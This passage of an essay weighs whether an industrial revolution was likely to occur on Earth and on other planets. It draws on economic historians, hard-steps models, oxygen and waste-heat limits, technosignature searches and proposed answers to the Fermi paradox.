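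Shatzmiller defends Islamic institutions more broadly by arguing that the economy grew under them between about 750 and 1100, so nothing in them prevented growth. This is a good answer to the claim that Islamic law made growth impossible. But the obstacle Kuran describes would matter most for businesses that needed capital from many investors over many years. Early Abbasid growth came from irrigation, new crops and trade, and did not depend on such businesses.

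## Would an industrial revolution have happened sooner or later?

Rome, Song China and the Abbasid caliphate all prospered for generations without industrialising. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, Goldstone (2002) argued that such periods, which he called efflorescences, were common. Medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China also had them, and none became an industrial society as a result, so growth alone cannot be what set Britain apart. Goldstone thought the difference was a combination of engines that burned fossil fuel, experimental science applied to production, and craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood basic mechanics. He called this combination "unlikely to have developed anywhere else in world history".

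### Why growth usually levelled off

In Goldstone's account, an efflorescence begins with a cluster of improvements in farming, transport or manufacturing. Income rises while the improvements spread, then levels off once most producers have adopted them and the population has grown to match.

Holland is the clearest example in Goldstone's *Dating the Great Divergence* (2021). He calculates that Dutch income per person rose by 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s, while the population grew by 37%. Better ships, windmills and drainage moved people into trade and other services, whose share of output rose from 48% to 65% in about twenty years. The structure of the economy then changed little for two centuries, and in 1800–1807 income per person was only 4% higher than in the 1590s.

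Britain's record before 1750 was fairly similar. Nearly all of its growth in income per person since 1270 came in two half-centuries, 1350–1400 and 1650–1700, and the population fell in both. Income per person rose by 135% over the whole period, but would have risen by only 12% without the growth in those two half-centuries.

Goldstone also finds that the most prosperous pre-industrial societies reached similar peak incomes of roughly $1,800 a year in 1990 prices. The similarity depends partly on which places he compares. He leaves out Holland as too small, and assumes that the richest part of China had 1.75 times the average Chinese income.

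In a reply also titled *Dating the Great Divergence*, Broadberry (2020) objects that Goldstone treats two different outcomes as one. Some economies stayed on a plateau after a burst of growth, while others fell back to where they had started. If plateaus had been normal, each burst would have begun from a higher level and incomes would have risen over the millennia. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, likewise describes efflorescences as gains that war, epidemics and natural disasters erased within a few generations. Goldstone can point to Italy, whose income was the same in 1750 as in 1500, but Broadberry seems right that Britain and Holland were unusually good at keeping their gains.

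If avoiding reversals in income was the important step, Japan may have been taking it too. Broadberry finds that Japanese income grew between 1450 and 1600, held steady, and grew again in the eighteenth century. Japan was poorer than Britain and grew more slowly, but its similar pattern is some evidence that Britain's path was not a fluke.

### Three explanations of the British case

The economic historian Robert Allen explains the Industrial Revolution through prices. In eighteenth-century Britain, wages were high compared with the cost of capital, and coal was cheap, so machines that would have lost money elsewhere made a profit. Engineers kept improving these machines until they were worth buying even in countries with low wages. If Allen is right, an industrial revolution requires a commercial society with the right prices rather than an unusual culture. Over enough centuries, a society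 with those prices would probably have come along.

In *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, Goldstone (2015) uses Allen's own figures to question the wage evidence. The table shows a labourer's income as a multiple of the cost of subsistence.

| Place | 1600–1649 | 1650–1699 |
|---|---|---|
| London | 2.83 | 3.49 |
| Amsterdam | 3.84 | 4.33 |
| Delhi | 2.96 | 2.99 |
| Southern English towns | 1.65 | 2.03 |
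| Lower Yangzi | 0.78 | 2.17 |

Goldstone argues that London wages matter little because manufacturers built their early cotton mills mainly in Lancashire. Wages in smaller English towns were no higher than in the lower Yangzi in the late seventeenth century. But he accepts that they rose clearly above Yangzi wages in the eighteenth century, when the main cotton machines appeared, so Allen's explanation may still work for cotton. It works less well for other inventions. Engineers improved the steam engine partly to save coal, which is odd if coal was so cheap, and new kinds of pottery did not replace workers. High wages may also have reflected better work. The eighteenth-century writer Arthur Young thought labour was generally cheapest where it seemed most expensive.

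Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), put more weight on luck. He argued that the richest parts of China and Europe faced similar shortages of land and fuel around 1750, and that Britain escaped them because it had coal close to its industries and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas. He estimated that replacing Britain's American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken 23 million acres of pasture, more than all of Britain's farmland. China's largest coalfields were far from the Yangzi delta, and it had no equivalent of the American colonies. Pomeranz's argument makes industrialisation look much less certain, since an equally advanced society without these resources could have stalled.

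Mokyr (2002), in *Why Was the Industrial Revolution a European Phenomenon?*, gives Switzerland and New England as examples of industry without coal, and Belgium and Germany as examples of industry without early colonies. But all four industrialised after Britain and could learn from it, so their success does not prove that an industrial revolution could have started without coal or colonies.

In Joel Mokyr's own explanation, a technique is a set of instructions that rests on some understanding of nature, which he calls its epistemic base. Before 1750 this base was usually very narrow. People made iron without metallurgy and farmed without organic chemistry. They could improve a method by trial and error, but they soon reached a limit because nobody knew why it worked. With a wider base, inventors could rule out hopeless ideas and adapt good ones to new uses.

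Science and technique could then improve each other. Mokyr (2025), in *The Past and Future of Innovation*, traces one such chain from Evangelista Torricelli's discovery of atmospheric pressure in 1643, through Otto von Guericke's vacuum pump, to Denis Papin's model steam engine of 1707. But Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, notes that steam had no significant effect on productivity for a long time. This fits Mokyr's view that the decisive change came after 1820, when the wave of invention gathered force instead of fading as earlier ones had.

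Mokyr won half of the 2025 Nobel economics prize "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress" (Nobel Prize, *Joel Mokyr*, 2025). The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) sets out three of these prerequisites. People had to understand why inventions worked, so that one improvement could lead to another. There had to be artisans and engineers who could turn designs into products, and Britain had many. Society also had to accept change, because new methods harm people who profit from the old ones. Britain's Parliament helped by giving interest groups a place to compromise and fewer ways to block new technology.

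### Could China have done it without Europe?

Of the three explanations, Mokyr's gives the least reason to think that someone else would have industrialised. He cites a Chinese text from the second century BCE with instructions for making a noise like thunder by putting boiling water in a vessel and sinking it in a well. This was an early observation of a principle behind the steam engine, but there is no firm evidence that anyone in China developed it further. Song engineers built an extremely sophisticated water clock, but China never developed a clockmaking trade and the knowledge disappeared.

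Useful inventions could also go unused for a long time in Europe. Chemists first made ether in 1540, but surgeons did not use it as an anaesthetic until 1842. Mokyr thinks that a world without Europe might have discovered smallpox vaccination, hot-air balloons and aspirin, which needed little theory. He sees no reason to expect that such a world would have invented the internal combustion engine or the microprocessor.

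These examples show that inventions can be delayed, but they are weaker evidence that an invention might never arrive. A delay of three centuries is short compared with ten thousand years of farming, and surgeons did eventually use ether. Mokyr recognises that the answer depends partly on the philosophical question of whether there is only one correct account of nature. If there is, other societies might have found it given enough time. If several very different sciences could work equally well, he thinks it very unlikely that China would have arrived at electromagnetism or quantum mechanics.

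Goldstone's later paper adds that many conditions had to come together, including a culture that valued innovation, skilled engineers, rules that let inventors profit, protection from foreign competition and a widespread understanding of atmospheric pressure. If ten conditions each had an even chance of occurring, independently of the others, all ten would coincide about once in a thousand cases. But conditions like these probably encourage one another, so the true odds could be far better. Rules that reward inventors, for instance, attract more engineers, who spread knowledge of how pumps work. Mokyr himself warns that an event with many necessary causes need not be unlikely.

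It is also hard to know which conditions were necessary. Goldstone criticises other historians for starting from Britain's success, finding something that made Britain different and inventing a story to connect the two. His own list of conditions is open to the same criticism, because it is also based on a single success.

### Farming began many times, industry once

Archaeologists now count at least eleven regions where people probably began farming independently. The table gives approximate dates for seven of the best known.

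| Region | Early crops | Approximate start |
|---|---|---|
| South-west Asia | Wheat, barley | 9000 BCE |
| Mexico | Squash, later maize | 8000 BCE |
| Andes and north-western South America | Squash, later potatoes | 8000 BCE |
| China | Millet, rice | 8000–6000 BCE |
| New Guinea | Taro, bananas | 5000 BCE |
| Eastern North America | Squash, sunflowers | 3000 BCE |
| West Africa | Pearl millet | 2500 BCE |

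The American cases are especially informative because nobody there could have learned farming from the Old World. Many human societies would evidently develop farming under the right conditions, though those conditions may have been quite demanding. People had lived as foragers for perhaps 200,000 years before any of these dates. Farming began in every case after the last ice age ended, so the warmer, more stable climate may have been a common trigger.

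Industry began only in Britain and then spread, while farming began independently in several places. This may be because industry spread much faster, rather than because industrial revolutions are much rarer than agricultural ones. Farming took about five thousand years to get from south-west Asia to Britain, while mechanical cotton spinning took about a century to get from Britain to Japan. If farming had spread that fast, it would have reached China and Mexico long before people there developed it themselves, and archaeologists would find only one origin.

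Suppose the rest of the world, left alone, would certainly have industrialised eventually, after an average wait of 1,000 years. If the chance was the same every year, there was only about a 10% chance of this happening in the first century. British methods could spread within that century, so we would see a single origin about nine times out of ten. We would see one every time if no other society could ever have industrialised. Industry's single origin therefore hardly helps us choose between these two possibilities.

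Contact with Europe also changed other societies before anyone could find out whether they would have industrialised on their own. Mokyr points out that China and Japan knew about the West for centuries, but it did not seriously disrupt their histories until the nineteenth century. Events after Britain industrialised therefore provide little evidence about how rare industrial revolutions are. The useful evidence is the number of societies that had a realistic chance to industrialise before Britain but did not.

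### What can six episodes show?

Suppose six episodes were comparable: Rome, Song China, the Abbasid caliphate, Renaissance Italy, Golden Age Holland and Britain. One of the six led to sustained growth, so the simplest estimate of the chance per episode is one in six, or about 17%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 64%. Six episodes would produce at least one success only about 2.5% of the time if the chance were 0.4%, and at most one success only about 2.5% of the time if it were 64%.

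If each episode independently has a chance p of producing an industrial revolution, the chance of at least one in n episodes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Even if p is small, this approaches 1 as n grows.

| Chance per episode | At least one success in 6 | At least one success in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2% | 8% |
| 1% | 6% | 18% |
| 5% | 26% | 64% |
| 15% | 62% | 96% |

An industrial revolution would be very likely within twenty episodes if each had a 15% chance of producing one, but unlikely if each had a 1% chance. Both values are well inside the interval, so we can't tell from the six cases whether industry was close to inevitable.

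The interval depends on the choice of cases too. Goldstone's list of efflorescences also includes classical Athens and medieval Europe, and a longer list would add more failures. With one success in twenty cases, the interval would run from about 0.1% to 25%.

The usual calculation also assumes that the number of episodes was fixed in advance, but the count stopped at the first success because Britain's example soon reached everyone else. Allowing for this lowers the top of the interval from 64% to 52% and leaves the bottom unchanged.

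A more serious problem is that the episodes were not independent. Paper and the compass reached Europe from China, and Arabic numerals came through the Islamic world. Ibn al-Haytham's work on optics appeared in Latin in 1269, and Europeans were making spectacles by the 1280s. Mokyr thinks the timing can hardly be a coincidence. If later societies, including Britain, could build on earlier ones, their chances of industrialising should have been better. If the chance began at 1% and doubled with each episode, there would be a 51% chance of at least one success in six, compared with 6% if it stayed at 1%.

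### Did techniques survive the collapses?

Someone who thinks an industrial revolution was bound to happen can therefore reply that regional collapses did not matter much. Rome fell and Song growth stopped, but useful techniques survived and spread, so the world as a whole kept advancing. Broadberry's objection to plateaus does not refute this, because techniques can survive a fall in incomes and then support a larger population.

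World population rose over the long run, though with long pauses. In the estimates Kremer used, it was 170 million in the year 1, 190 million in both 200 and 400, and 265 million in 1000. It reached 360 million in 1300 before falling to 350 million in 1400. The early figures are too uncertain for the exact pauses to mean much, but the overall rise is large enough to suggest that more techniques survived than disappeared.

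Knowledge also became harder to lose. According to Mokyr, Europeans rarely lost a technique after about 800, and clocks, windmills and printing spread across much of the continent. Techniques were still lost elsewhere, as the disappearance of the Song clock shows, but by the later Middle Ages a local disaster was less likely to destroy knowledge that people in several countries shared.

Mokyr's argument about knowledge answers this reply better than the collapses do. If people accumulate techniques without understanding them, they may support a larger population and still run into the same limits. On this view, the world needed a new way of producing knowledge as well as more techniques. But the scientific knowledge behind that change had also travelled between societies. European optics built on the work of Ibn al-Haytham, who had built on Greek geometry. Because techniques and knowledge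 survived and spread, an industrial revolution was more likely to happen somewhere in the connected societies of Europe, Asia and North Africa than it would have been in any one of them alone.

That still leaves the date very uncertain. If a new efflorescence began once a century and each had a 15% chance of leading to industry, the average wait would be about 700 years. If the chance stayed at 1%, the average wait would be 10,000 years, roughly as long as people have farmed.

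## Would civilisations on other planets follow the same path?

Even a wait of 10,000 years between farming and industry is short on a planet that stays habitable for billions of years. If farming societies elsewhere were as likely to industrialise as those on Earth, most that survived long enough would do so. But Earth is the only planet where anyone has found life, let alone farming or industry, and nobody could have asked the question on a planet that never got that far.

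### One planet, seen from the inside

Whether one living planet in ten eventually produces an industrial civilisation or only one in a billion, every astronomer in the universe lives on a planet that did. Earth's industrial revolution therefore fits both figures equally well. This is an observer selection effect, in which the evidence people can see depends on the conditions that allow people to exist.

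The effect also applies to dates. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the end of an early period of heavy meteorite impacts. This may not show that life starts easily, because if the later steps towards observers usually take a very long time, observers will mostly find themselves on planets where life happened to start early. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) recounts how David Spiegel and Edwin Turner worked through the probabilities and found that estimates of how easily life starts depend mostly on what one assumes beforehand. Life's early start on Earth is compatible both with life being nearly certain to arise and with it being astronomically improbable.

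*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) gives a precise version of the problem. Its example is a universe with N observers, each with the same tiny chance, ε, of having exactly the memories of a woman called Alice. The chance that Alice exists is about N × ε, so on this basis alone, her existence always favours a universe with more observers. But if Alice thinks of herself as a random draw from all observers, the chance of drawing her is 1/N. Multiplying the two chances gives ε, which doesn't depend on N, so her existence is no evidence about how many observers there are. Not everyone accepts the random draw, but without it Alice could be nearly sure that the universe has many observers without any astronomical observations.

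Alice's circumstances are still some evidence about proportions. In another of their examples, she knows that she was born in Wales but knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. If she starts by thinking that every split of the combined population is equally likely, her birthplace should raise her probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4. Her reasoning is sound, but the United States actually has about a hundred times as many people as Wales. People who generalise from Earth's history to other planets are in much the same position.

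*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) takes a more optimistic view. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying the number of suitable planets by the fractions that develop life, intelligence and technology, and by how long civilisations last. The paper argues that any such model has to account for the one civilisation we know about. A model that predicts far fewer than one in the observable universe would make humanity's existence extremely unlikely, so it is probably wrong.

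The paper acknowledges that this argument is disputed. The argument also has a gap, because the universe may extend far beyond what telescopes can see. If it does, a civilisation could be almost certain to arise somewhere even if most regions the size of the observable universe had none, and its members would always find at least one civilisation, their own, in their region. Even if the argument is right, humans could be alone in the Galaxy.

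### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the timing of human evolution makes intelligent life look rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) sets out his reasoning. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in total. Carter assumed that the pace of evolution is unrelated to a star's lifetime, so he found it odd that the two figures are within a factor of two.

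Carter considered three explanations. If intelligence usually evolves in much less than 10 billion years, humans should have appeared on a much younger Earth. It would be a strange coincidence if the usual time were about the same as the Sun's lifetime. But if intelligence usually takes far longer, most planets run out of time, and the few where it does evolve are likely to have used up much of the time they had. Carter chose the third explanation and suggested that evolution has to pass one or two "hard steps", each of which usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable.

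We can learn very little about how hard a step is from when it happened. Suppose a step takes 100 billion years on average, and planets are habitable for 5 billion. Only about one planet in twenty will complete the step, and those that do will take about 2.5 billion years on average. If the step takes a trillion years instead, only one planet in two hundred will complete it, but those that do will still take about 2.5 billion years on average.

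When there are several hard steps, the chance of completing them all rises steeply with the time available. Doubling the time makes each step about twice as likely, so completing two steps becomes four times as likely and completing six becomes 64 times as likely. In general, the chance is proportional to T^n, where T is the time available and n is the number of hard steps. Robin Hanson, who proposed the growth modes, also works on this problem. His 2021 paper with Martin and colleagues, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, notes that cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953. A human cancer typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell, and cancer risk does rise with age as a power law.

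On planets that complete all n hard steps in time, the steps divide the available time T into n + 1 roughly equal parts. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate n. They put Earth's habitable period at about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. If 1.1 billion years is a typical gap, n is 5.4/1.1 − 1, or about 4. If they instead use the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear, n is 12 or 13. They settle on 6, but this estimate is not very secure, because choosing a different gap can triple it.

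Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. These arose about 0.84 billion years apart on average, which fits the model quite well. Each also seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues argue that an event can look unique without being unlikely.

A step in evolution may seem to have happened only once because the other species that took it died out. Plants and algae descend from a cell that absorbed a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did the same thing independently about 100 million years ago, although biologists long thought it had happened only once. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody today would know about them. The first species to succeed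 may also prevent others from doing the same, much as British industry reached other countries before they could develop their own.

Mills and colleagues also explain why humans might have appeared late even if no step was hard. People need air with more than half of today's oxygen level, and Earth's atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of the planet's history. Carter had rejected fast evolution because he could think of no reason for a long delay, but the slow rise of oxygen is a good reason for one.

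This greatly weakens Carter's argument but does not show that the steps were easy. Mills and colleagues say they have not refuted the hard-steps model. Oxygen may also rise much more slowly on most planets, or never reach a high level, in which case the hard step was geological. The selection effect applies here too, because observers do not evolve on planets where oxygen comes too late.

### What industry needs

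Intelligent animals on another planet may have no way to smelt metal. Balbi and Frank (2023) argue in *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* that advanced technology depends on fire, which needs more oxygen than animals do. Copper melts at 1,083°C and iron at about 1,535°C. Early metalworkers reached such temperatures by burning wood or charcoal in air. The table gives the approximate oxygen levels that Balbi and Frank report.

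| Oxygen in the air | What it allows |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | Complex single cells and very small multicellular life |
| 2% | Animals about 1 mm long with a simple circulation |
| 12% | Animals the size of the smallest mammals |
| 16% | Paper burns, but is very hard to light |
| 18% | Open fires become practical |
| 21% | Present-day Earth |
| 35% | Probably the most that land plants could survive, because of wildfires |

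A planet whose atmosphere is between 12% and 18% oxygen could have fairly large animals but no furnaces. Earth may have been in this range for tens of millions of years, around 180 to 200 million years ago. A tool-using species that evolved then could not have cast metal.

Balbi and Frank consider other sources of heat, such as focused sunlight, volcanic heat and natural nuclear reactions. None is as widely available or as easy to carry as firewood. Fluorine and chlorine can also support burning, but they are so reactive that an atmosphere is unlikely to contain much of either. The argument that oxygen is necessary is strong for early metalworking on a planet like Earth but weaker as a universal rule, because people have thought much harder about the path humans took than about any other.

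Water is another obstacle. According to *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans* (2023), species that live in the sea may lack the raw materials and energy sources to build technology. Poor visibility under water may also make the ability to plan less useful to animals, and so less likely to evolve. Hanson and colleagues think a large fraction of planets are ocean worlds, so these limits could prevent technology from developing on many planets that are suitable for life.

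Industry on Earth also relied on coal, which freed Britain from the limits of firewood. A planet whose air can support fire has probably buried a lot of carbon, because oxygen builds up when dead plants and microbes are buried before they rot. But that carbon doesn't have to lie in thick seams near the surface, so easily mined coal may well be an accident of Earth's geology.

Finally, Kremer's theory of growth requires ideas to accumulate, which happens only if individuals learn from one another. Such learning is less clearly an accident because, as Mills and colleagues point out, other species also use tools, communicate and pass learned behaviour from one generation to the next. Humans do far more of this, and nobody knows why. Several related human species may have been developing in the same direction until ours displaced them. Mills and colleagues also note that an industrial species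 could have lived hundreds of millions of years ago without leaving traces that geologists would recognise.

Of these conditions, only the melting points of metals are certain to be the same everywhere. The 18% oxygen threshold probably holds on any planet with air like Earth's, but levels above it may be rare.

### How long could growth last on one planet?

If a civilisation does industrialise, heat limits its growth on any single planet, because almost all the energy it uses ends up as heat, whatever the source. Humanity uses about 180,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 2 × 10^13 watts. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at 1,360 watts per square metre. Earth reflects 30% of it and absorbs the rest, which averages 238 watts per square metre over the whole globe, or 1.2 × 10^17 watts in total.

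The Earth therefore absorbs about 5,900 times as much energy as people use. If energy use grew 1% a year, it would equal the amount absorbed in ln(5,900)/ln(1.01), or about 870 years. The starting point hardly matters, since using only a tenth as much energy today would add just 230 years.

Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate when waste heat would become dangerous. A planet gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. If technology adds heat Q to absorbed sunlight of 238 watts per square metre, the temperature rises by a factor of (1 + Q/238)^(1/4). The first threshold they consider is a rapid warming of about 6°C, which might be enough for a global collapse of biodiversity. The second is a temperature of about 42°C, at which so much water vapour rises high into the atmosphere that the planet gradually loses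 its oceans. The table applies their formula to today's energy use.

| Warming | Extra heat (watts per m²) | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 20 | 630 | 310 |
| 42°C | 172 | 840 | 420 |
| 55°C (technology matches sunlight) | 238 | 870 | 440 |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use kept growing by about 1% a year. They assume that the planet reflects a fixed share of sunlight and that all the energy used becomes waste heat. They leave out climate feedbacks, which could make the warming worse.

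Solar power also warms a planet, because dark panels absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Even perfect panels add heat equal to about 30% of the power they collect, so if energy use grew by 1% a year, switching to solar would delay the waste heat problem by only about 120 years. Covering the whole planet with perfect panels would warm it by about 27°C and leave no more sunlight to collect.

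The limit applies to energy, not to GWP, and people can produce more value with the same energy. But if energy use stayed flat, GWP could keep growing exponentially only if the value produced per unit of energy did too. In Hanson's next growth mode, the economy would double every two weeks. If energy use grew at the same rate, after about 25 weeks technology would produce as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

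Balbi and Lingam see three possible outcomes: a civilisation destroys itself, slows its growth in energy use, or moves its energy use into space. Moving into space raises the limit on energy use, since heat given off there does not warm the planet. But other stars are too far away to help in time, because reaching even the nearest with chemical rockets would take about 100,000 years, roughly a hundred times as long as the heat limit allows. Exponential growth in energy use can therefore only be a brief phase for a civilisation that stays on its planet, and any civilisation that outlasts this phase must have slowed that growth or moved its energy use into space.

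### Growth laws in the search for civilisations

Astronomers who search for technosignatures, signs of technology detectable from another planetary system, have to guess how civilisations develop. The best-known guess comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who assumed in 1964 that energy use would keep growing by 1% a year. He calculated that in 3,200 years humanity would use energy as fast as the Sun emits it, and in 5,800 years as fast as 100 billion stars do. He also defined three types of civilisation by their energy use. Type I is close to humanity's level, Type II uses the whole output of a star, and Type III uses that of a galaxy.

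The last part of this forecast is physically impossible. Even at the speed of light, a civilisation could travel only 5,800 light-years in that time, and most of the Galaxy is further away. The assumed growth rate also depended on when the forecaster was writing. According to *Projections of Earth's technosphere: Luminosity and mass as limits to growth* (2025), later work by Sebastian von Hoerner assumed growth of 7% a year, which matched the data of the time, but energy use now grows by only about 2%.

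Later writers turned Kardashev's types into a continuous scale, on which humanity is at about 0.73. Balbi and Lingam calculate that waste heat would stop a civilisation on an Earth-like planet at a level between 0.85 and 0.9. That range looks too low by their own equations. A level of 0.9 means 10^15 watts, or about 2 watts per square metre, which would warm the Earth by only 0.6°C. The 42°C threshold corresponds to a level of about 1.1.

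In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) developed ten scenarios for Earth in 1,000 years instead of a single forecast. They listed options for the economy (scarcity or plenty), politics (rule by one, a few, everyone or nobody), society (hierarchical or distributed) and technology, then removed combinations that contradict themselves. Three of the scenarios have stable societies with no growth, two have collapsed into a stable state, one alternates between growth and collapse, and four are still growing. Only one of those four grows fast enough that it might expand to other stars.

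Even this scenario has fairly slow growth by historical standards. Its energy use reaches about 17,000 times humanity's current level after 1,000 years, which takes growth of just under 1% a year, compared with an average of about 2% in the industrial era. In the other nine scenarios, energy use reaches at most about 33 times today's level, which takes growth of 0.35% a year. Haqq-Misra and colleagues stress that the scenarios are not predictions and have no probabilities attached. We therefore can't use the one in ten that grows rapidly to estimate what share of real civilisations would.

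A second paper, *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026), simulates collapse and recovery in the same ten scenarios. Each civilisation uses up a stock of resources at a fixed rate. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, stays dormant for some decades, and restarts with part of its original stock. The main result is the duty cycle, the fraction of the 1,000 years for which the civilisation is active. It ranges from about 0.38 to 1.

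These results follow almost directly from the inputs. In the scenario called "Living with the Land", the civilisation starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. After each collapse it is dormant for 100 years, recovers 60 units and uses them up in 24 years. That gives 384 active years in 1,000, a duty cycle of 0.38. In two other scenarios, civilisations use up no resources and face no disasters, so they cannot collapse and their duty cycle is exactly 1. Technology grows by a fixed amount each year and has no effect on resources or disasters, so a civilisation in this model cannot use new technology to overcome a shortage. Blanco and colleagues say that their values for collapse and recovery are not based on observation.

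In *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), the radio astronomer Michael Garrett assumes nearly the opposite, that technology grows exponentially. He also assumes that we can detect a civilisation only after its signals become strong enough and before it starts using methods we do not know how to look for. If its technology grows a millionfold between those points, the detection window lasts about 20 doubling times.

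The last column of the table uses Garrett's optimistic guesses for how often planets develop life, intelligence and technology. With these guesses, the number of civilisations we could detect now is about 0.01 times the length of the window in years.

| Doubling time of technology | Detection window | Detectable civilisations in the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | 500 years | 5 |
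| 5 years | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 20 years | 0.2 |

In *SETI's blind spot* (2026), Garrett uses the same model to argue that AI could speed up technology so much that most advanced civilisations are detectable only briefly. Earth's radio signals offer some support. From about 1930 to 1990 they came mainly from a few powerful transmitters, and since then they have come mainly from billions of weaker digital devices. A search would be more likely to find slow-growing civilisations, because they stay detectable for longer.

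The doubling times have a much weaker basis. The first two come from the inventor Buckminster Fuller's estimate that human knowledge doubled every 100 years until 1900 and every 25 years by 1950. American income per person has doubled about every 41 years since 1820, with little sign of speeding up. Like Kurzweil, Garrett defends exponential growth by arguing that new technologies take over as old ones level off. He accepts that growth may pause, and that old beacons or huge structures could remain visible for much longer.

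Kardashev and Garrett also disagree about how visible an advanced civilisation would be. Kardashev expects a civilisation to use more energy and become easier to see as it advances, while Garrett expects it to become invisible. Both can be right only if technology keeps advancing while energy use levels off, because a civilisation that uses a star's output has to give off waste heat, which Garrett himself recommends searching for.

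None of these models is evidence about how civilisations grow, because each one assumes a growth law. Kardashev assumed that energy use grows by a constant percentage, Garrett assumed the same of technology, and Blanco and colleagues assumed growth by a constant amount. Haqq-Misra and colleagues chose a growth pattern for each scenario. None of them derived a sequence of ever-faster revolutions.

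### What does the silence rule out?

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked over lunch where everybody was. As Mills and colleagues explain, even slow ships could cross the Galaxy in about 100 million years, and the Galaxy is about 10 billion years old. A civilisation that spread between stars would have had plenty of time to reach Earth, but there is no sign that any has.

The lack of radio signals is weak evidence, because astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the possible frequencies, directions and times. Searches for heat are more informative. A civilisation that used most of its galaxy's starlight would make the galaxy unusually bright in infrared, and a large survey found no obvious examples. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), this result supports the view that such civilisations are rare or absent, but does not rule out machines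 that spread using less energy.

Hanson and colleagues argue that expanding civilisations exist but have not reached us yet. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, and prevents new civilisations from arising there. They reason that humans seem to have appeared very early. Small stars can last for trillions of years, and if intelligent life requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing it. Most civilisations should therefore arise in the distant future. Grabby civilisations would explain why humans appeared so early, because they would eventually fill the universe and leave no room for later ones.

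The empty sky then suggests that grabby civilisations expand very fast. If they moved slowly, their light would reach us long before they did, and we would probably see large regions they had altered. Civilisations travelling at close to the speed of light arrive soon after their light, so few others see them coming. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

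The model is a consistent explanation of the silence, but the silence is not evidence for it, because the silence was used to estimate the speed of expansion. The model also relies on hard steps. If the slow rise of oxygen explains why humans took so long, as Mills and colleagues suggest, there is much less reason to think that humans are early. Small stars may also be poor places for life, although Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path like Earth's. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) adds that the model is in tension with the principle that our part of the universe is typical, but that astronomers could test it by searching distant galaxies.

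Even grabby civilisations would not keep growing exponentially. A sphere that expands at a constant speed has a volume proportional to the cube of its age, so its growth rate is 3 divided by its age. After 1,000 years it grows by 0.3% a year, and after a million years by 0.0003%, about the same as Hanson's estimate for human foragers. To grow faster than this for long, a civilisation would have to keep increasing what it produces in the space it already occupies.

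*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) suggests that we may see no sign of aliens because exponential growth is unsustainable. The argument that aliens should be here by now assumes that they would spread as humans spread over the Earth. But human populations that grow exponentially often run short of resources, and others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, have not grown that way. Civilisations elsewhere might therefore have stayed small, or might have expanded and collapsed. The absence of aliens would then be evidence only against civilisations that keep growing fast. *The Grass of the Universe* (Likavčan, 2025) similarly argues that intelligent species either destroy themselves before they attract attention or are too busy looking after their planets to attract it.

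The waste-heat calculation supports Haqq-Misra and Baum's claim that exponential growth cannot last, but their explanation of why nobody is here is weaker, because a civilisation could fill a galaxy without exponential growth. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, and a frontier moving at 6 kilometres a second, about a third of the speed of the Voyager 1 spacecraft, would cross it in 5 billion years. Every civilisation would therefore have to stop expanding, not just slow down. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) makes a related objection, that limits on growth cannot explain the silence by themselves if they stop only some civilisations before they leave home.

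Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, give a reason civilisations might stop growing. Studies of cities have found that output and energy use rise faster than population. Such growth is hyperbolic, so it ends in a crisis unless something changes. A major innovation can postpone the crisis, but the next one follows after a shorter interval. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a civilisation linked into a single global city will eventually face crises faster than it can innovate. It would then either burn out or recognise the danger and give up growth for stability.

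A published comment, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, argues that a civilisation is more likely to keep growing, with occasional periods of reorganisation, than the paper it responds to suggests. Growth could also slow without a collapse or a collective decision to give it up, as population growth did on Earth during the demographic transition. The evidence from cities may also be a poor guide to planets, because a city, unlike a planet, can draw people and fuel from elsewhere.

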